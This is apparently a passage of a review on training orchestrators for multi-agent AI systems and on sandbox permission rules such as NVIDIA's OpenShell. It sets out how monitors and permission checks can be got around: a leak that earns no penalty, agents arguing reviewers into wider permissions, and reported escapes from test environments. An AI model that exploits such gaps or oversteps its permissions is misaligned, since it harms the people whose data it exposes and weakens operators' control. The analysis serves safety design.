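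| Benchmark | Qwen executors: E³-Orch | Best rival | GPT-5-mini executors: E³-Orch | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 35.0 | 33.5 | 73.2 | 69.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 31.5 | 28.0 | 63.8 | 61.5 |
| MATH500 | 90.4 | 88.1 | 98.0 | 97.3 |
| ALFWorld | 70.2 | 68.8 | 95.1 | 93.2 |
| WebShop | 62.7 | 58.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 |
| GAIA | 20.5 | 17.2 | 45.7 | 43.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 7.8 | 6.6 | 26.2 | 24.1 |

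The lead over the best rival is consistent but small, at 0.7 to 3.8 points. Better executors helped far more, raising the ALFWorld score by about 25 points. Orchestration still improves substantially on a single agent on some tasks. On GAIA, GPT-5-mini working alone in a standard loop of reasoning and tool use scored 29.1.

E³-Orch also achieved 1.16 to 1.59 times the performance per token of the best competing method. This measure counts the executors' output tokens, weighted by price, but not the orchestrator's tokens.

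Removing parts of the method, with Qwen executors, shows what each part contributed. Each cell gives the score and then the weighted output tokens per task, in thousands:

| Version | Mathematics | Household and shop | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 52.3 / 6.2 | 66.5 / 3.3 | 14.2 / 10.4 |
| Ordinary separate runs, no shared histories | 48.8 / 7.8 | 62.3 / 4.4 | 10.0 / 11.8 |
| Plain success rate as performance reward | 50.1 / 6.5 | 63.2 / 3.3 | 12.5 / 10.9 |
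| No cost reward | 50.6 / 11.3 | 65.1 / 5.7 | 13.5 / 12.9 |

Removing shared histories lowered scores by about four points. Removing the cost reward lowered them by less than two but raised spending by 24% to 82%, even though the orchestrator could solve tasks for less. The reward has no term for harm, so there is no reason to expect training to keep harm low either.

The learned orchestrator could also use executors added after training. Performance improved when Liu and colleagues added a third executor, whereas MasRouter, a rival router, lost 7.8 to 9.0 points when they extended its set of executors or the executors' profiles. A robot supervisor that has learned one value per task policy would need retraining to use a new policy. But the tests measured only performance and efficiency, and safe behaviour learned on one set of tasks often transfers poorly to others. A profile that lists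 an executor's abilities, cost and tools also gives the orchestrator little information about how that executor might cause damage.

### Money, delay and valid plans

Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Uno-Orchestra*, train a single model to split a task and choose both a worker model and a type of action for each subtask. Only certain pairs of worker and action are admissible, which works like a simple initiation set. The model first imitated 61,201 successful runs by a stronger teacher. It then learned by reinforcement learning on 2,976 questions that the teacher had failed. The reward at the end of a run is

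R = b [ (1 − α) + α (1 − c) ] + (1 − b) S

where b is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, c is the money spent on a scale from 0 to 1, and S is a bonus of at most 0.10 for well-formed plans. With α at 0.1, as in the experiments, a free correct answer earns 1, the most expensive correct answer earns 0.9, and a wrong answer earns at most 0.1. The orchestrator therefore can't profit from being cheap and wrong.

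Uno-Orchestra's model can choose to answer directly, which ends the run. Reinforcement learning therefore influences when it stops, although there is no separate reward for stopping at the right time. Across 13 benchmarks, Uno-Orchestra averaged 77.0% on the first attempt, about 16% above the strongest system with a designed workflow, at roughly a tenth of the cost per question.

Suppose the records agent finds the customer's new address by sending the customer's whole file to a stranger. If the address is correct, this reward is the same as for a run that costs the same but keeps the file private.

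A designer could add a penalty for such leaks, but this kind of training provides little signal about rare harms. Uno-Orchestra's training compares eight runs of each question. If one run in a thousand leaks an address, 99.2% of the groups of eight contain no leak, and the penalty has no effect on them. One pass through all the questions would still produce about 24 leaks, so the training would have to run in a simulated office.

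In *Training the Orchestrator*, Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026) train a small model as an orchestrator by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. Their system, HALO, turns a request in ordinary language into a formal planning problem and repairs it until a conventional planning program can solve it. The orchestrator picks which of 21 agents acts next. To train it, they generated example runs with GPT-5-mini and kept those that ended in a plan accepted by a validator, a program that checks whether the plan reaches its goal. After further filtering, they had about 12,000 to 15,000 training examples, each pairing a situation with the agent chosen in it.

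Three fixed rules handle the obvious cases: a cold start, a syntax error and a finished plan. The loop ends when the validator accepts a plan or the step limit is reached, so the learned model doesn't control when the loop stops. HALO did at least as well as GPT-5-mini as the orchestrator across 11 planning domains, and cut orchestration costs from $0.18 to $0.004 per task.

A weakness of imitation is that a successful run can include useless or risky steps, and the filter keeps them all. The validator is also a limited safeguard, because it checks a plan against a formal description that the agents themselves write and edit. If they leave out a restriction, such as a ban on entering a certain room, a plan that breaks it can still pass.

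Even a system with safety in its name follows the pattern. Safe-MoMA, which Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) describe in *JT-Safe-V2*, chooses between a single model, a single agent and a team of agents. Its orchestrator's reward is

task success − λ_c × computing cost − λ_l × delay

The safety training applies to the underlying JT-Safe-V2 model, which receives a penalty when another model flags an answer as breaking the safety guidelines. The orchestrator's reward has no such penalty.

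None of these four systems trains its orchestrator under an explicit limit on harm. Four systems are too few to show that no such orchestrator exists, but Zhang's overview of representative work gives some further evidence. It marks security benchmarks as studying safety directly and does not mark any of its groups of training methods that way.

### Permission rules outside the model

Operators can also restrict what an orchestrator's agents can do without changing the orchestrator's reward. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* runs each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with controlled access to files and networks. An agent has no access by default, and the operator grants permissions for the declared task. A separate program checks the agent's outgoing requests against the operator's policy, and can let the agent read from a service but not write to it. NVIDIA calls this program a supervisor,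 but it applies fixed rules and does not choose among task policies.

The rules run outside the agent's process, so nothing the model writes can change them directly. Passwords stay outside the sandbox, and the checking program inserts them only after approving a request. The restrictions also cover any programs the agent starts. This matters for orchestrators because, as NVIDIA warns, a sub-agent may otherwise inherit unintended permissions.

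Developers could download OpenShell by March 2026, according to Campus Technology's *NVIDIA Intros Open Source Tools for Building and Deploying AI Agents* (2026). In September, NVIDIA (2026) made it part of a larger safety platform, citing recent cases in which agents at leading AI companies had broken out of test environments. The platform adds Sentry, a monitor that runs on separate hardware. Sentry can quarantine and stop an agent that tries to cross its software boundary, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon*. These claims are NVIDIA's own, not the results of independent tests.

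OpenShell resembles the verified gate of Wan and colleagues because the operator sets the permitted requests without relying on the model's judgement. Engineers can replace the orchestrator without changing the rules. OpenShell also includes a policy prover, which uses formal logic either to show that a set of permissions stays within the operator's boundary or to find an action that exceeds it.

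However, a permitted action is not necessarily safe. A rule that lets the messaging agent email customers also lets it email the wrong customer. Someone must still decide what to permit, and the prover checks only the permissions included in its model. OpenShell also has no counterpart to a fallback controller. Refusing a request is often harmless in an office, but it could leave a refund recorded in one system and missing from another.

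The agent can also influence its permissions indirectly. When a rule blocks it, it may propose a policy change for a person to approve or reject. Unless the reviewer judges each proposal independently of the agent's arguments, this breaks Wan and colleagues' condition that whatever proposes actions must not be able to expand the set of permitted actions. A tired reviewer who sees many proposals is likely to approve a bad one eventually.

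Training the orchestrator with the rules in place could help, as with the robot's safety filter. In E³-Orch, for instance, a plan that failed because of a blocked request would lose its completeness reward, so the orchestrator would learn to avoid plans that need forbidden access. But it would also learn to prefer any permitted route to the same result, including harmful ones the operator had not thought to forbid.
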